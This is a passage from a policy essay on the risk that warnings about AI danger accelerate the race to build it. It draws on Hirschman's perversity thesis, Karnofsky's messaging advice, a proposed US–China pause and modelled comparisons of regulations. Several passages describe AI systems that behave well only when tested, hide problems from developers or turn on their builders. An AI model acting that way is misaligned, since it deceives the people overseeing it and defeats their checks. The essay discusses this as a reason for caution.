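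That reasoning was stronger in 2013 than it is in 2026. People worried about AI then expected to have decades, so delaying a warning by a few years would have lost little. Now a law that takes two years to pass may arrive too late. Waiting another year would also probably teach people little about whether warnings speed up AI. More than ten years after the founding of OpenAI, well-informed people still disagree about whether the early warnings did so and by how much.

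The opposite view is that uncertainty leaves the ordinary duty to warn in place. People in danger have a strong claim to know about it, and telling them does them a definite service. Whether a warning would accelerate the race is a guess about remote effects that depend on other people's choices. If a warner has no idea whether those effects would be good or bad, they give no reason to speak or to keep quiet, and the claim of the people in danger is reason enough to warn them.

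This argument is weaker when the warner has some idea of how people might react. Altman's 2015 emails show how fear of AI can lead to a plan to build it, and a warner who knows about them can't treat that reaction as pure speculation. But there are equally specific examples of warnings helping, such as the researchers who took up safety work after reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Knowing that both happen isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

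A very cautious person might choose the option with the least bad worst case. Gan takes a similar approach to regulation, asking which promises a government could keep at every level of research productivity that it can't rule out. Neither speaking nor staying silent is safe in this sense, because a warning could lead a government to start a disastrous crash programme, and silence could disastrously forgo a treaty that a warning would have brought about. Caution therefore doesn't automatically favour silence, although silence can feel more cautious because nobody will blame the person who kept quiet.

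### Hirschman and the perversity thesis

People argued that good intentions backfire long before anyone worried about AI. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) collected examples from two centuries of politics. He explained that opponents of a popular reform seldom attack its goal. They accept the goal, or pretend to, and argue that the reform will produce the exact opposite, a claim he called the perversity thesis. Critics of the French Revolution said that the pursuit of liberty would end in tyranny, and critics of poor relief said that it created more poor people.

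Hirschman named two other standard objections to reform: that it will change nothing that matters (the futility thesis) and that it will endanger something people already value (the jeopardy thesis). Critics have made all three objections to warnings about AI. Some say that the warnings started the race, others that the race would have come anyway, and others that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hirschman noted that it is hard to maintain both that a movement is sharply counterproductive and that it has no effect. A critic who says that warnings started the race but could never slow it needs to explain why they influence founders but not governments.

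The argument can be made against any reform, so its plausibility is no evidence that it is true in a particular case. Hirschman thought perverse effects were real but much rarer than people claimed. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause a few accidents, but they are very unlikely to increase total deaths.

Hirschman had checked one such claim. Colombia passed a land law in 1936 to help tenants become owners, but according to most local accounts, it led landlords to evict them. After studying the historical record, he concluded that critics had unfairly maligned the law and that it had several useful results. He also suspected that people enjoy the perversity thesis because it makes them feel cleverer than the reformers.

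Acting on the thesis can do harm too. In 1834 Parliament accepted that poor relief encouraged idleness and made the workhouse the only form of help. Officials separated families and made the poor wear special clothes. By Hirschman's account, the public reacted so strongly that the argument stayed discredited for a long time. If people kept silent about AI for fear of a backfire, their silence would also have victims, who would be harder to notice.

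*The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that Hirschman's three objections, though sometimes well supported, are often "evidence-free speculations". The claim that warnings accelerate the AI race is supported by more than speculation, at least for the founding of OpenAI, where Altman's posts and emails survive. There is much less evidence that warnings sped up AI as a whole or increased the danger overall.

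Hirschman's reasons for doubting perverse effects also apply only partly to AI. He expected reformers to notice such effects and correct them, because governments make most policies in small steps and learn from each one. The people who warned about AI got little feedback for years, and by the time Altman thanked Yudkowsky in 2023, nobody could undo the founding of OpenAI. Seat belts also affect many drivers a little, so the careless ones can't outweigh the rest, but a warning can have a large effect through one reader who starts a laboratory, even if it leaves millions of others unmoved.

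Hirschman hoped his lecture would make reformers guard more carefully against perverse effects. People who warn about AI can do that by changing what they say, whom they tell, when they speak and who speaks.

### What to say

In his essay on spreading messages, Karnofsky says he thinks it is risky to stress only that powerful AI is important and may come soon. He thinks it is also risky to say only that AI is dangerous, without explaining how, or to mention only the dangers that are easiest to understand. Either message may lead listeners to conclude that their side had better build it first. Listeners with a crude idea of the danger may also relax too early, because they may decide that the whole worry was a mistake if the harm they pictured doesn't happen.

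He preferred messages that give a listener reasons to slow down. The most important was that AI might develop goals of its own and turn on everyone, including the people who built it. He also wanted people to know that an AI could learn to behave well only when tested. He compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. Someone who understands this won't be reassured when alarming incidents become rarer, since developers may only have trained their systems to hide the problem.

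Karnofsky also suggested telling people that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it, and that research on controlling AI is admirable. These messages give a worried listener something to do other than build AI.

Explaining all this takes time. Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand the subject well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he thought repeated conversations between people who know each other were usually better than viral posts. One reader complained that Karnofsky's essay relied on five or ten others to explain its ideas. But Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than any conversation among friends could. Nobody has tested which approach is more likely to lead someone to build AI.

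### Asking for something specific

If a warning describes a danger but proposes no remedy, listeners choose their own, and a security official is likely to choose trying to win the race. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, followed its gloomy scenario *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, which includes a proposal. Semafor reports that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced research. In the new scenario, the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

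*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes a deal in which the two governments would forbid the rapid jumps in ability that could come from AI doing AI research, and would publish the methods used in the largest training centres. They would allow several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of ability. If the deal collapsed, the chips built under it would be destroyed, for example with kill switches that the rival country controlled. An official would learn from this proposal, as from any other warning, that AI is extremely powerful. But the proposal also addresses the fear that China would cheat, which a bare warning does not.

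The value of c depends on what a warning asks for, and the most obvious request may not be the best one. Gan applied his model to the White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. He concluded that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as it did before.

In the same model, a rule that made every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the laboratories would respond by moving more of their remaining computing power into the race. A common limit on research that delayed AI by no more than a year would lower it to 47%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show how to compare two requests. The limit would cut the risk by 28 points and the safety rule by 21, so the limit is the better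 request unless it is less than about three quarters as likely to be adopted as the rule.

A demand that governments will certainly refuse achieves nothing directly, though it may make a milder demand look reasonable. A specific request can also be the wrong one. Einstein and Aschenbrenner both warned of a danger and clearly asked for faster work.

### Whom to tell

Most voters have no means of building AI, but they can press politicians to restrict it, so warning them carries little risk of creating a new competitor. Officials can restrict AI too, but they can also fund it. Karnofsky worried most about national security officials, who he thought were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten everyone. Anyone warning such officials should probably begin with the risk of losing control of AI, because they may remember only what they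 hear about its military power.

Private warnings seem safer than public ones because the speaker can choose the listener, answer objections, correct misunderstandings and share details that would help competitors if they became public. But private listeners are often the people with the most power to build the technology, so a private warning to a billionaire is more likely to lead to a new laboratory than a talk in a town hall. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was private, and so was the conversation in which Hassabis is said to have alarmed Musk.

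Private warnings also leave out the people who face the danger. Politicians rarely restrict a rich industry unless voters want them to, so a campaign that stayed private might never lead to a law. Someone could combine public and private warnings by telling the public plainly what the danger is but taking evidence about particular systems to regulators first.

### When to speak

Early warnings leave more time to prepare, but listeners have to imagine a danger they can't see. In 2023 some people who worried about AI feared that their campaign had succeeded too soon. They thought that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, politicians who had spoken up would look foolish and be harder to persuade when the danger became real. The incidents of 2026 have made that embarrassment less likely, but anyone who names a date in a warning still risks it.

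*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports a more hopeful view of late warnings. Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, expects the danger to become easier to see if AI improves gradually. People now have to extrapolate to understand why advanced AI could be dangerous, but as AI gets closer to that point, they would only have to look at what existing systems could do. He therefore thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. If progress suddenly sped up, however, people might have little time to act after seeing the danger, and the first laboratory to benefit could be years ahead of the rest.

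People warning about AI danger can prepare for both possibilities by working out the details of an agreement before it has much support, as the AI Futures Project has tried to do, and pressing for it after an incident, when politicians are paying attention. A warning is also more likely to change something when legislators are debating a bill than when no decision is pending. Relying on incidents alone would be a mistake, because public concern could fade as soon as developers learned to prevent the visible ones.

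### Who should speak

Listeners judge a warning partly by what the speaker has to gain. A warning from an executive probably advertises a particular company more than one from an independent scientist or an employee who resigns, although nobody has tested whether the same words lead to different amounts of investment depending on who says them.

Executives have the advantage of being able to offer to bind themselves. A chief executive who asks for a limit and publishes the terms the company would accept gives a government something to negotiate with. If the same executive also says a rival country must not reach powerful AI first, as Amodei does, officials have a reason to keep racing, whether or not he is right about the rival.

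For governments, the speaker's nationality may matter more. When an American scientist calls for restraint, an American official can still say that the Chinese won't pause. That reply would be harder to make to a joint warning from leading American and Chinese researchers that asked the same thing of both governments. Such a warning would give each government some evidence that people on the other side see the same danger, though it wouldn't prove what the Chinese leadership intends.
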